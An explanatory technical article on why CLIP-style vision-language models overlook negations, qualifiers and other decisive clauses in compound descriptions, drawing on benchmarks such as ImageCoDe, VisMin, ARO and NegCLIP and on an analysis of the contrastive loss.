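# Why vision-language models miss decisive clauses in compound descriptions and retrieve the wrong image

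## How a description is matched to an image

Text-to-image retrieval means finding the image in a collection that fits a written description. The usual tool is a vision-language model, which is trained on images paired with text. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021. These models work well with short, simple captions but are much less reliable when a description contains several statements and one of them determines which image is right.

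Given the query "A man stands at a whiteboard in a bright room, he is holding a marker, and there is no text," a CLIP-style model may well choose a photograph of this scene with handwriting all over the board over one with a blank board. The photograph with handwriting matches everything in the query except the last clause. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *A Neural Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Framework for Image Retrieval from Linguistically Complex Text*, reported that pretrained models ignored this clause and so picked the wrong image. Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, found a similar error with the query "umbrella and no person", for which CLIP-style models retrieved images with both an umbrella and a person.

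### The parts of a description

The whiteboard query is a *compound description*, a text that makes several statements about one image. Each statement, such as "he is holding a marker", is a *proposition*. Li and colleagues used a program to split their test descriptions into propositions, and about nine in ten yielded two or three.

The *decisive clause* is the part of a description that separates the right image from the best wrong candidate. It depends on what else is in the collection, so grammar alone can't identify it. "There is no text" is decisive when the best wrong candidate is the photograph with handwriting. If that candidate were instead a photograph of the same man with empty hands and a blank board, "he is holding a marker" would be decisive, and "there is no text" would not distinguish the two images.

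A decisive clause can name an object, as the clause about the marker does. It can also be a *negation*, which states that something is absent or untrue ("there is no text"). Or it can depend on a *qualifier*, which narrows a statement about an object without naming a new one, as in "the *left* hand", "a *half-erased* board" or "*only* one marker".

### From words to a score

CLIP is a *dual encoder*. It has one network for text and one for images, and they do not interact until each has reduced its input to a single vector.

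On the text side, a tokenizer first splits the query into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adds a special token at each end. CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens. The text encoder, a transformer, then gives each token a vector, its hidden state, and revises it layer by layer using information from other tokens. In CLIP, a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The *end-of-text token* comes last, so its hidden state can reflect the entire query, and CLIP uses it as the summary of the text. A linear layer then maps this hidden state into the space that texts and images share. In *Clipstral* (2026), a technical report on a dual encoder from the French company Mistral, the result is a list of 1,024 numbers, and the clause "there is no text" can affect the search only through those numbers.

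Nearly all current models use a Vision Transformer to encode images, according to the review of earlier work in *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026). The transformer cuts the image into small squares and treats them much as the text encoder treats tokens. Clipstral produces one vector for each 28-by-28-pixel square, so a 224-by-224-pixel image gives 64 vectors. It keeps the largest value at each position across the 64 vectors, and a linear layer turns the result into another list of 1,024 numbers. The final vector from either encoder is called an *embedding*.

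The model then scales both embeddings to length one, so that only their direction counts, and takes their dot product:

$$s(I,T)=v^{\top}t=\sum_{k=1}^{d}v_k\,t_k$$

Here *I* is the image and *T* the text, *v* and *t* are their unit-length embeddings, and *d* is the number of entries in each. The dot product of two unit vectors equals the cosine of the angle between them, so it is called *cosine similarity*. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. To answer a query, the system scores the images and sorts them by score. If the photograph with handwriting gets 0.31 and the one with the blank board gets 0.30, the photograph with handwriting ranks first.

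This procedure does not check the propositions one by one. A clause lowers the score of an image that contradicts it only to the extent that it moves the text vector away from that image. Negations can have little effect on the ranking. Alshehri and colleagues used CLIP to rank photographs from COCO, a standard set of captioned everyday scenes, first by "a X" and then by "no X" for a range of objects. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean the same order.

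### How training places the vectors

Before training, the two encoders produce unrelated vectors. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the original CLIP paper, aligned them with 400 million image-text pairs from the web, in batches of 32,768 pairs. Training of this sort is *contrastive*: it raises the score of each true pair above the scores of the mismatched pairs in the same batch. The loss, which is the quantity that training pushes down, is the same in CLIP and in *Clipstral*:

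$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i}\frac{\log p_i+\log q_i}{2},\qquad p_i=\frac{\exp(\gamma s_{ii})}{\sum_{j}\exp(\gamma s_{ij})},\qquad q_i=\frac{\exp(\gamma s_{ii})}{\sum_{j}\exp(\gamma s_{ji})}$$

*B* is the number of pairs in the batch, and *i* and *j* each run from 1 to *B*. The score of image *i* with caption *j* is $s_{ij}$, the dot product of their unit-length embeddings, so $s_{ii}$ is the score of a true pair. The fraction $p_i$ is the share of image *i*'s total weight across all the captions that falls on the right one, and it works like a probability. The fraction $q_i$ is the same share for caption *i* across all the images. A share of 1 adds no penalty because its logarithm is 0. Smaller shares have negative logarithms, which the minus sign turns into larger penalties. Dividing by 2 and by *B* averages over both directions and all pairs. With CLIP's batch size of 32,768, a model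 that gave every pair the same score would have a loss of about 10.4, the natural logarithm of the batch size.

The remaining symbol, *γ*, is one divided by the *temperature*. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, and multiplying them by *γ* widens the differences between them before the exponential turns them into weights. CLIP's temperature is a learned parameter that started at 0.07 (a *γ* of about 14), with *γ* capped at 100. A caption whose cosine similarity is 0.05 higher than another's gets about twice the weight when *γ* is 14 and about 148 times the weight when *γ* is 100. The temperature doesn't affect the ranking in a search, because multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

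Later models kept this scheme but changed some details. Google's SigLIP judges each image-caption pair separately as a match or a mismatch rather than comparing it with the whole batch, which makes large-scale training easier. Dual encoders in common use in late 2026 include its successor SigLIP 2 and TIPSv2, both from Google, PE-Core and MetaCLIP 2 from Meta, C-RADIOv4 from Nvidia, and Clipstral. C-RADIOv4 uses SigLIP 2's text encoder. The original CLIP is still used in other systems. Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP Is Shortsighted*, point to its text encoder in image generators such as Stable Diffusion and its image encoder in models that generate text about images.

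### Cross-encoders and multimodal language models

A *cross-encoder* processes the text and the image together, so it can relate each word to each part of the picture before it outputs one match score for the pair. A *multimodal language model* is a language model that takes images as input and can answer questions about them, such as whether the board in a photograph is blank.

The categories overlap in practice. *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two retrieval tools built from one Alibaba multimodal language model. The embedding model is a single network that converts a text or an image into a vector. At search time it works like a dual encoder, scoring matches by cosine similarity. The reranker is a cross-encoder that receives the query and the image in one prompt, with an instruction to judge whether the image meets the requirements.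 Its score is calculated from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token.

Search systems for large collections use dual encoders because an image's embedding does not depend on the query. The operator of a photo archive can compute all the image vectors once, store them, and then encode only the incoming text. *Towards Closing the Performance Gap in Cross-Modal Place Recognition* (2026) describes this arrangement in a system that finds places from written descriptions. Approximate nearest-neighbour methods can find close vectors among billions by comparing the query with only a small part of them.

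A cross-encoder scores a query and an image together, so it has to run on every image again for each new query. Miech, Alayrac and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Fast and Slow*, timed a model of this type on one graphics card at 4 seconds per query for 1,000 images and 19 seconds for 5,000. At that rate, a million images would take about an hour. When a dual encoder first picked the ten best candidates and the cross-encoder re-ranked only those, a query took 0.12 seconds with either collection. However, an image that the dual encoder leaves out of the first ten can no longer be ranked first.

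*Can Frontier LLMs Match Natively Multimodal Embeddings?* (Dutta and Kanungo, 2026) measured how long models took to rank 25 candidate images for each of 1,000 queries. Two multimodal language models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, took 6,100 and 9,415 seconds. Two commercial embedding models took 0.66 and 1.16 seconds once all the vectors were available. These figures somewhat overstate the embedding models' advantage, because getting the vector for a new query took about two seconds, compared with six to nine seconds for a language model to rank one query's images. The larger advantage is scale, since one query vector can be used to search the whole stored collection, while a language model ranks only 25 images in that time.

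### Hard negatives and Recall@k

A *hard negative* is a wrong caption or image that differs from the right one in a single detail, like the photograph with handwriting on the board. A *foil* is a caption changed just enough to make it false of the image. In an example from *Clipstral*, the true caption describes the Seine in Paris, a green rental bike and golden statues on a bridge, and in the foil the statues are white. In *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) built false captions by swapping words, so that a caption about a horse eating grass and a zebra drinking water instead describes the zebra eating grass and the horse drinking water.

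Many authors use "hard negative" more loosely, for any wrong candidate that scores high. Li and colleagues collected such negatives for the Qwen models by retrieving the top candidates for each query with an embedding model. They kept the candidates not labelled "relevant", except those that scored so high that they were probably correct answers nobody had labelled.

*Recall@k* is the share of queries for which the labelled image is among the top *k* results. If the labelled image comes first for 550 of 1,000 queries and is in the top three for 800, Recall@1 is 55% and Recall@3 is 80%. The table gives Mistral's measurements of Recall@1 for text queries, in percent, with each model at its best image size. Captions average 13.5 tokens in COCO and 141.5 in DOCCI, which has detailed, paragraph-length descriptions.

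| Model | COCO | DOCCI |
|---|---|---|
| Clipstral | 55.5 | 93.8 |
| PE-Core-G | 57.3 | 84.9 |
| TIPSv2-g | 59.9 | 82.7 |
| C-RADIOv4-H | 57.5 | 82.0 |
| MetaCLIP 2-bigG | 50.8 | 81.8 |
| SigLIP 2-g | 56.1 | 75.9 |

Every model does better on the long descriptions, by roughly 20 to 38 points, even though the models lose clauses. This is probably because a short COCO caption may fit several images equally well, while a paragraph contains far more detail than is needed to pick one scene out of a varied collection. PE-Core-L, a smaller Meta model, accepts only 32 tokens and so never receives most of a DOCCI paragraph, but it still ranks the right image first for 71.3% of the queries.

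A model can ignore a clause and still rank the candidates correctly if the clause isn't needed to tell them apart. If the collection doesn't include the handwritten board, the blank one ranks first whether or not "there is no text" affects the text vector, and the result counts as a success under Recall@1.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled all the words in the COCO captions before the search. CLIP's Recall@1 fell from 30.1% to 20.5%, and that of BLIP, a vision-language model from Salesforce, fell from 63.5% to 50.5%. The researchers call such losses marginal, but that understates CLIP's, which was about a third of its correct answers. Still, both models kept most of their correct answers, even though shuffled captions don't show which noun an adjective or a "no" belongs to. The researchers think this is because few images in such collections have similarly worded captions, so a model can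 usually find the right image by knowing which things a caption mentions.

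## Near-identical images, where one missed clause picks the wrong one

A model can miss a clause and still retrieve the right image if the rest of the query singles it out, as it usually does in a varied collection. But if every candidate shows the same man at the same whiteboard with the same marker, the rest of the query fits them all equally well, and only the last clause can distinguish the right image.

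The formula for the score shows why. For two candidates with embeddings $v_1$ and $v_2$, the lead of the first over the second is

$$s(I_1,T)-s(I_2,T)=(v_1-v_2)^{\top}t$$

Whatever the two image vectors have in common cancels out when we compare their scores. The difference $v_1-v_2$ is large between a whiteboard and a street scene, and many words in the query contribute to one image's lead over the other. Between two near-copies, the difference is small and comes from the one detail that separates them, along with incidental variation in lighting and framing. If the text vector *t* doesn't capture the clause about that detail, the incidental variation decides the ranking.

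Researchers who build hard tests therefore choose the non-matching images deliberately, and their choice determines which missed clauses the test can detect. Dutta and Kanungo filled their sets of 25 with the images whose captions were most similar to the target's. The benchmark in *Logit-Attention Divergence* (2026), which tests multimodal language models, uses the images whose CLIP vectors are closest to the target's. It first discards any image with exactly the same object categories as the target, so that only one image fits the query. This also excludes pairs that share all their objects and differ only in a qualifier, such as a half-erased board and a full one.

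### ImageCoDe

*Image Retrieval from Contextual Descriptions* (Krojer, Adlakha and colleagues, 2022) introduced ImageCoDe, a test built from near-identical images and human-written descriptions. It has 9,402 sets of ten images and 21,202 descriptions, 2,306 of them in the test split.

Some sets come from Open Images, a collection of 1.74 million photographs, and each contains one photograph plus the nine closest to it by CLIP vector. Most sets come from videos of weddings, cooking and other subjects. The researchers cut each video into scenes and collected frames that differed by at least a fixed amount from those already chosen, until they had ten. They dropped frames with a lot of overlaid text so that people would describe the picture rather than the text.

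Paid workers then saw the ten images with one marked as the target, and wrote a description that would let someone else find it. Their instructions were to give only the differences needed to identify the image and not to mention the other nine. In effect, they wrote decisive clauses, such as "No bridesmaid visible at all," which is one complete description.

Other workers tried to find the target from the description. A test description stayed in the dataset only if at least two of three people found the target, and across all splits this check removed 26.5% of the descriptions. Human accuracy on the test split is 90.8%, which is somewhat inflated because the check had already removed the descriptions that most people got wrong.

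The researchers also labelled a sample of 200 validation descriptions for nine features that might make them hard, and another 800 for four of those features, including negation. The table gives the percentage of descriptions with each feature. One description can have several.

| Feature | All | Video frames | Static pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 70.5 | 72.2 | 65.3 |
| Quantities | 48.5 | 47.7 | 51.0 |
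| Context (makes sense only beside the other images) | 47.3 | 57.3 | 6.6 |
| Occlusion (something hidden or partly out of frame) | 45.5 | 54.5 | 8.6 |
| Co-reference ("her", "it") | 41.5 | 42.4 | 38.8 |
| Small details | 26.3 | 31.6 | 5.1 |
| Negation | 17.9 | 20.7 | 6.1 |
| Time ("just begins to") | 15.0 | 18.5 | 4.1 |
| Properties of the shot, such as blur | 12.0 | 13.9 | 6.1 |

Negation here means explicit wording such as "not", "unseen" or "no person". The phrase "the board is blank" would not count, although it also means that something is absent.

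### Scores from 2022 to 2024

All figures below are percentages of test descriptions for which the model picked the right image. Picking at random gives 10%. The first five rows are from Krojer and colleagues, and the BLIP rows are from *ContextBLIP* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2024).

| Model | All | Video frames | Static pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, not trained on the task | 22.4 | 15.6 | 47.8 |
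| CLIP, fine-tuned with random negatives | 24.3 | 17.1 | 51.3 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned with negatives from the same set | 28.4 | 20.0 | 60.0 |
| The same, with a module that compares the ten candidates | 27.7 | 19.6 | 58.4 |
| The same, with the order of video frames added | 29.9 | 22.0 | 59.8 |
| BLIP, not trained on the task | 28.1 | 15.9 | 74.4 |
| BLIP-2, not trained on the task | 29.4 | 16.3 | 79.2 |
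| ContextBLIP, not trained on the task | 31.0 | 18.8 | 77.1 |
| ContextBLIP, fine-tuned | 35.7 | 24.4 | 78.5 |

Fine-tuning CLIP on 16,594 of these descriptions added less than two points when the wrong images in each batch came from unrelated sets. Such batches are easy because the objects alone identify the right image. Using the other nine images of the set as negatives added another four points with the same descriptions. On its own, the module that compares candidates did not help CLIP, and the best variant also needed the order of the frames as input.

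Krojer and colleagues also tested two cross-encoders, UNITER and ViLBERT. Although these models can relate each word to each part of the image, their best variants reached only 25.7% and 24.5%. CLIP is larger and was trained on far more data, so comparing them with CLIP doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture.

ContextBLIP builds on BLIP, used here as a cross-encoder. Lin and colleagues left BLIP's weights unchanged and added a small module with 2.4 million parameters, which they trained on two tasks. One was to judge whether a caption matches an image. The other was to reconstruct the parts of the image that the caption's words attended to most, which had been hidden. The aim was to tie words to small regions. For the fine-tuned version, the researchers also added a transformer that compares the ten candidates. On video frames, removing the small module lowered the fine-tuned model's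 score by 1.7 points, and removing the comparison lowered it by 1.0. NDCR, the method by Li, Hu and colleagues that splits the description into propositions, scored 34.1% overall and 26.1% on video, where it did slightly better than ContextBLIP.

Over these two years, the best score rose from 60.0% to 79.2% on static pictures but only from 22.0% to 26.1% on video frames. *Pragmatic Inference with a CLIP Listener for Contrastive Captioning* (2023) excluded the video sets because they were too hard for the models of the time.

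Lin and colleagues also tested GPT-4V, OpenAI's multimodal language model of 2023, on three random samples of 50 descriptions of each kind. On video descriptions, it chose correctly 20% to 22% of the time, compared with 20% to 26% for ContextBLIP. On static ones, it chose correctly 44% to 54% of the time, compared with 78% to 82%. With samples of 50, the difference on video is well within chance, but the difference on static pictures is not. Two of the published GPT-4V errors involve descriptions of something that can't be seen. One description says that no hands are visible, and the other describes a girl whose mouth is wide open but whose teeth can't be seen. For the first, GPT-4V picked the wrong image and stated that it showed no hands.

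These results are old. The newest model on the leaderboard kept by McGill NLP, the university group behind the dataset, dates from December 2022. In February 2024 the group released a version with two images per description because models at the time could not easily process ten at once, according to its *ImageCoDe* page. The multimodal models of 2025 and 2026 appear to have no published scores on the ten-image task, so 35.7% shouldn't be taken as the limit of what current models can do.

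*VisMin* (2024) tests models on pairs of images that differ in one object, attribute, count or spatial relation, with a caption for each image. A model gets credit only if it picks the right image for both captions, so guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. A model that ignores the changed detail will tend to pick the same image both times and so score close to zero.

| Percentage of pairs correct | Object | Attribute | Spatial relation | Count |
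|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 83.6 | 69.7 | 4.7 | 30.6 |
| GPT-4o | 96.2 | 90.5 | 50.5 | 78.3 |
| Humans | 95.5 | 91.2 | 92.8 | 96.8 |

On VisMin, CLIP scored 4.7% on spatial relations, far below chance, as we would expect if swapping "left" and "right" barely changed the text vector. GPT-4o did much better on every kind of change and matched people on objects, but it still failed on half the spatial pairs. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and VisMin has no category for negation.

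### What makes a description hard

Krojer and colleagues looked for properties that correlated with errors on ImageCoDe. Accuracy fell slightly as descriptions got longer (a correlation of −0.11) and rose slightly as the images in a set got further apart (0.22). Squaring these correlations shows that description length accounts for about 1% of the variation in accuracy, and the distance between images for about 5%.

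Neither number is strong evidence. The descriptions average only 23 tokens, so the first provides little evidence about paragraphs. The second uses CLIP to measure how far apart the images are, so if CLIP's image encoder misses a detail, the measured distance will not reflect it. By this measure, video frames are closer together than static pictures by a factor of only 1.13, yet CLIP's accuracy on them is a third as high.

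The features in the first table were more informative, because accuracy dropped sharply on descriptions with negation, occlusion or small details. Lin and colleagues report that CLIP, without training on the task, was 21.8% accurate on all validation descriptions, but 11.7% accurate on those with negation, 14.1% on those with occlusion and 9.9% on those with small details.

Negation is more than three times as common in the video sets as in the static ones, and the video sets are harder with or without it, so CLIP's failures on negated descriptions don't by themselves show that it can't handle "no". The published percentages allow a rough correction. They imply that about 80% of all labelled descriptions, and about 93% of those with a negation, belong to video sets. CLIP's validation accuracy is 14.9% on video and 51.6% on static pictures. If negated descriptions were as hard as other descriptions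 of the same type (video or static), CLIP would get about 17% of them right (0.93 × 14.9 + 0.07 × 51.6). The table repeats this calculation for the other models.

| Model | All descriptions | With negation, expected from the share of video | With negation, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, not trained on the task | 21.8 | 17 | 11.7 |
| BLIP, not trained on the task | 28.4 | 21 | 11.4 |
| ContextBLIP, not trained on the task | 30.6 | 24 | 19.0 |
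| CLIP, best fine-tuned variant | 30.6 | 25 | 17.3 |
| ContextBLIP, fine-tuned | 38.5 | 32 | 25.2 |

The larger share of video accounts for roughly 40% to 60% of the drop in each case. A gap of about 5 to 10 points remains in all five models, so negated descriptions are probably harder in themselves.

That still doesn't show that the word "no" is the cause, because the features overlap. "No bridesmaid visible at all" contains a negation, but it also depends on what is out of view. Some frames show only part of a bridesmaid's body, which a viewer can identify as hers only by matching the dress or flowers with another frame. A model that understood "no" perfectly could still get this wrong. Comparing only static pictures would remove some of the overlap, but only about a dozen of the 1,000 labelled descriptions are for static pictures and contain a negation. Tests built for negation, such as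 NegBench, are better suited to the question.

For descriptions that involve small details, the same correction predicts a score of 16% for CLIP, but it scored 9.9%. That gap is at least as large as the one for negation. Even a plainly worded description can refer to a few pixels that the image encoder has averaged away.

In one of Lin and colleagues' case studies, complicated language can't explain BLIP's failure. The description says that there are two girls and that the black-haired one is hiding her face behind a hand. BLIP gave all ten images almost the same score, about 0.100. It did the same for "Two girls in the frame" alone, which has only one proposition and no negation.

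Wording also appears to matter. *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning* (2023) tuned a captioning model to write captions that tell images apart, then used its captions of the ImageCoDe validation images as search queries for CLIP. With no training on the task, CLIP beat the best earlier result with human descriptions, which was 29.9%. Its image vectors therefore held enough information to separate many sets that it got wrong with human descriptions.

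### Deleting the clause to find the fault

For a single wrong result, scoring each image against three texts can help show whether the model missed the detail in the image or misread the clause. The texts are the full query, the query without the suspect clause, and the positive form of that clause alone, in this case "there is text".

Suppose three models each get the whiteboard query wrong. The scores below are invented. In each cell, the first number is the score for the blank board, which is the correct image, and the second is the score for the board with handwriting.

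| Text | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full query, ending "and there is no text" | 0.300, 0.310 | 0.300, 0.310 | 0.300, 0.310 |
| Query without that clause | 0.304, 0.314 | 0.305, 0.303 | 0.290, 0.330 |
| "There is text" | 0.210, 0.211 | 0.190, 0.240 | 0.190, 0.240 |

The full query can't tell the models apart, since all three put the handwritten board ahead by 0.010.

Model A does not detect the writing. "There is text" should fit the handwritten board much better than the blank one, but the two scores are almost the same. Deleting the clause also leaves the lead unchanged at 0.010. The difference between the two image vectors contains almost nothing that corresponds to text, so training the model to handle "no" correctly would not fix this result, though a sharper image or a better image encoder might.

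Model B can detect the writing, since it scores the handwritten board 0.050 higher than the blank one for "there is text". Without the clause, it correctly ranks the blank board first, by 0.002. Adding "and there is no text" shifts the scores by 0.012 towards the handwritten board, which then ranks first. This is *affirmation bias*, the tendency to treat "no dog" much like "dog".

Model C detects the writing and responds to the "no". Without the clause, the handwritten board leads by 0.040, perhaps because most whiteboards in the training photographs had writing on them. The clause cuts that lead to 0.010, but the handwritten board still ranks first.

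In a fourth possible pattern, "there is text" separates the images but deleting the clause changes nothing, which means the text vector omits the whole clause. This always happens when the clause falls beyond the model's token limit.

With a dual encoder, the test takes little compute, because the image vectors are already stored and it needs only two more text embeddings. Model A's scores could also mean that the text encoder barely represents the phrase "there is text". Scoring that phrase against an obvious pair, such as a printed poster and a bare wall, would check this. Deleting a clause also shortens the query, which can shift scores by itself, so a second comparison should replace the clause with an irrelevant one of similar length. Differences of a few thousandths on one pair of images may be noise, and diagnosing the model rather than a single search requires many pairs.

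The test also needs a clause with a clear positive form. "There is no text" has one, but the positive form is less clear for an ImageCoDe description of a knife placed to cut an onion "without having fully cut deeply into it yet". Deleting those words removes both a negation and a statement about how far the knife has gone, so the change in score would not show which mattered.

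## What web captions and contrastive training reward

Model B in the last example can detect writing on a board, but it treats "there is no text" much like "there is text". Its training probably explains much of this. Web captions rarely mention what is absent from a picture, and when they do, contrastive training seldom penalises a model for ignoring the negation.

### Captions rarely mention what is absent

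OpenAI's training captions for CLIP are private, so researchers count negations in public collections instead. In *Know "No" Better*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) searched three collections used to train OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, for captions containing "no", "not" or "without".

| Collection | Captions | With a negation word | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 414 million | 2.91 million | 0.70% |
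| DataComp-1B | 1.38 billion | 10.4 million | 0.75% |
| LAION-2B | 2.08 billion | 19.3 million | 0.93% |

The 0.7% figure is for LAION-400M, so it isn't an upper limit for web captions in general. A keyword count is also a rough measure, because it misses words like "empty" and "bare" and includes captions whose negation has nothing to do with the picture. Such captions couldn't teach a model what an absence looks like. For example, one LAION-400M caption promises that you will not fail with a technique for cooking ribs, and another is about changing a car battery without losing settings.

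Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, estimated that about 0.1% of LAION-2B captions contain a negation that a viewer could verify in the image. They found "not" or "n't" in 0.8% of captions, then checked 100 of the matches by hand. The estimate is probably somewhat low, because the search left out "no" and "without" and so would miss "a beach with no people". For comparison, the word "black" appears in 3.2% of the captions.

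The researchers attribute the shortage to how people communicate. People don't caption a picture of a dog and a cat with "there are no parrots" unless someone has brought up parrots. To test this, the researchers asked paid workers to caption the same 100 COCO photographs under different instructions. Under COCO's original instructions, 2 of the 100 captions contained a negation that was true of the picture, compared with 52 when the instructions explicitly asked for negations. When the COCO instructions were combined with a minimum of 50 words per caption, none of 50 captions contained a negation.

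More data of the same kind doesn't help much either. Kamath and colleagues tested whether OpenCLIP models of several sizes could pick the one true caption from sets of four, each of the form "a photo of a chair that is not red". Guessing would be right 25% of the time, but the smallest model was right 11.5% of the time and none of the larger ones did better than 13.2%. Adding captions translated from other languages raised the smallest model's score only to 15.5%.

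Rarity may not be the whole explanation, because even 0.1% of LAION-2B is about two million captions. How much a model learns from them depends on the loss. Kamath and colleagues point out that a negation usually comes after the caption has named the most obvious things in the picture. Those things are generally enough to match the caption to its image.

### What one hard negative does to the loss

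CLIP's developers chose an easy training task because it was more efficient. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports that they first trained a model to predict the exact words of each caption. Predicting only which words occur, in any order, was three times as efficient. Matching whole captions to images, still without using word order, was a further four times as efficient. The final CLIP's text encoder can represent word order, but its training task is still to pick the right caption from a batch.

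The loss formula shows how little this task can require. Suppose an image of a blank whiteboard has a caption ending "and there is no text", and the model gives the pair a score of 0.30. The batch also contains 32,767 random captions, about street scenes, dogs and so on, and each scores 0.15 with the image. With a temperature of 0.01, *γ* is 100, and the image's part of the loss is

$$-\log p_i=\log\left(1+32{,}767\,e^{-100(0.30-0.15)}\right)=\log(1.010)\approx 0.010$$

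The loss is the same whether or not the word "no" affected the caption's vector. Learning to use the word could reduce the loss on this image by at most 0.010.

Now add one foil to the batch, the same caption ending "and there is text". A model that ignores "no" gives it 0.30 as well:

$$-\log p_i=\log(1+1+0.010)\approx 0.698$$

This is close to the natural logarithm of 2, the loss of guessing at random between two captions. If the model learns to score the foil 0.05 lower, the loss drops to 0.017. Training also pushes each wrong caption's score down in proportion to its share of the image's total weight. The foil has about half that weight, while each random caption has about 0.000015%.

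The foil has no image of its own, so it doesn't affect the other half of the loss, in which the model picks an image for each caption. That half stays at 0.010, so the two halves average 0.354 for this pair. If the batch also contained a photograph of the handwritten board, both halves could rise.

In a real batch, the random captions' scores would vary. A single caption at 0.25 would add 0.007 to the sum inside the logarithm, two-thirds as much as all 32,767 captions at 0.15 together. The few closest captions therefore provide much of the training signal. But even these usually describe different objects, so the model can lower their scores without using the word "no".

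The foil's effect also depends on the temperature. At CLIP's starting temperature of 0.07, the same scores give a loss of 8.25 with or without the foil, because the random captions together contribute far more to the loss. Foils start to matter once the model can tell unrelated scenes apart.

A caption and its foil would rarely appear in the same random batch, even if the web supplied both. Suppose each of CLIP's 400 million captions had exactly one foil in the collection. A caption shares its batch with 32,767 others, so the chance that its foil is among them would be about 1 in 12,000. Over CLIP's 32 passes through the data, only about one caption in 380 would ever be in a batch with its foil.

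### Retrieval with shuffled words

Yuksekgonul and colleagues made a similar argument in 2022, based on tests with shuffled captions. If a model can still find the right image when the query's words are scrambled, it doesn't need to use word order to pass the test. They tested the vision-language models CLIP, BLIP, FLAVA and X-VLM on 5,000 test images from COCO and 1,000 from Flickr30k, another set of captioned photographs.

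They scrambled the captions in five ways. The harshest shuffled all the words. A more revealing one shuffled only the nouns and adjectives. In one example, this turned "a blue ball behind a green chair" into a green ball and "a remarkable chair". The sentence still looks roughly grammatical, but the adjectives describe the wrong things. The table gives Recall@1, in percent, for finding an image from its caption, averaged over three random shuffles.

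| Model | COCO, original | COCO, nouns and adjectives shuffled | COCO, all words shuffled | Flickr30k, original | Flickr30k, all words shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 30.1 | 24.4 | 20.5 | 59.1 | 42.3 |
| FLAVA | 38.8 | 28.7 | 26.0 | 66.4 | 46.7 |
| X-VLM | 61.0 | 46.2 | 45.0 | 85.5 | 70.8 |
| BLIP | 63.5 | 51.3 | 50.5 | 86.9 | 77.0 |

The models kept about two-thirds to nine-tenths of their original scores when all the words were shuffled. Each kept a larger share on Flickr30k, probably because a collection of 1,000 images has fewer that are easy to confuse.

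Shuffling only the nouns and adjectives hurt BLIP and X-VLM almost as much as shuffling every word, so these models seem to make some use of which adjective goes with which noun. CLIP's result is harder to interpret because it lost 5.7 points when the nouns and adjectives were shuffled and 5.3 when all the other words were, so part of its loss may come from the odd word order itself.

The researchers also cut the images into nine pieces and rearranged them. CLIP's Recall@1 on COCO fell to 20.9% and BLIP's to 48.8%, about the same as when they shuffled the words in the captions. A model can therefore do fairly well on these tests without using the positions of objects in the picture.

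Contrastive training is a retrieval task within each batch, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues concluded that a model can reach a low loss while ignoring the order of words in a caption. Their argument shows that this shortcut exists, but not that any given model takes it. It is also better evidence about word order than about missing clauses, because a shuffled caption still contains every word of the decisive clause.

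To check whether models take the shortcut, the researchers built ARO, a benchmark in which a model must choose the true caption for an image. In one part, the false caption reverses a relation, as in "the grass is eating the horse". In another, it swaps two attributes, so a crouched cat and an open door become an open cat and a crouched door. CLIP chose correctly 59% of the time on relations and 62% on attributes, where guessing would score 50%.

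### NegCLIP

If random batches almost never contain both a caption and its foil, the obvious fix is to put both in the same batch deliberately. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did this when they fine-tuned CLIP to create NegCLIP.

They started with a small CLIP model, ViT-B/32, and the COCO training captions. A program labelled the parts of speech in each caption and swapped two nouns, adjectives, adverbs, verb phrases or noun phrases, producing up to five altered versions of each caption. They dropped captions with nothing to swap. They also used CLIP to find the three images in the set most similar to each image.

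During training, each image brought one of its three similar images into the batch, along with that image's caption. Every caption also brought one of its foils. The model then had to pick each image's caption from all the true captions and all the foils:

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(\gamma s_{ii})}{\sum_{j}\exp(\gamma s_{ij})+\sum_{j}\exp(\gamma s^{-}_{ij})}$$

Here $s^{-}_{ij}$ is the score of image *i* with the foil of caption *j*. The other half of the loss, $q_i$, is unchanged and covers only the true captions, because no image matches a foil. Training took five passes through the data on one graphics card, with a batch size of 1,024.

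Fine-tuning on COCO could change the scores by itself, so the researchers also trained a version without the foils or the similar images. The table gives accuracy in percent for all three models. In the word-order test, the model chooses between the original caption and four scrambled ones, so chance is 20%.

| Test | CLIP | Fine-tuned without hard negatives | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 59 | 63 | 81 |
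| Attributes | 62 | 65 | 71 |
| Word order, COCO | 46 | 36 | 86 |
| Word order, Flickr30k | 59 | 50 | 91 |
| Recall@1, COCO text to image | 30 | 42 | 41 |
| ImageNet classification | 75 | 74 | 72 |

Ordinary fine-tuning improved retrieval by 12 points but made the model worse at recognising the right word order, as we would expect if retrieval doesn't depend on word order. NegCLIP kept nearly all of the retrieval gain and did far better on word order, but lost three points on ImageNet.

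The 81% on relations is an average that weights 48 relations equally, which hides a large failure. "To the left of" and "to the right of" make up about 65% of the test cases, and NegCLIP scored 50% on each, which is chance level. On "behind", it scored 29%, down from CLIP's 56%. On "wearing", it scored 99%, up from CLIP's 47%.

The false caption for "wearing" has a shirt wearing a man, which anyone can reject without seeing the picture. But swapping the objects in "a cup to the left of a plate" produces an equally plausible caption. This pattern suggests that NegCLIP learned partly to recognise absurd sentences, which would not help it find an image from a sensible query.

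### Tests that can be solved without the image

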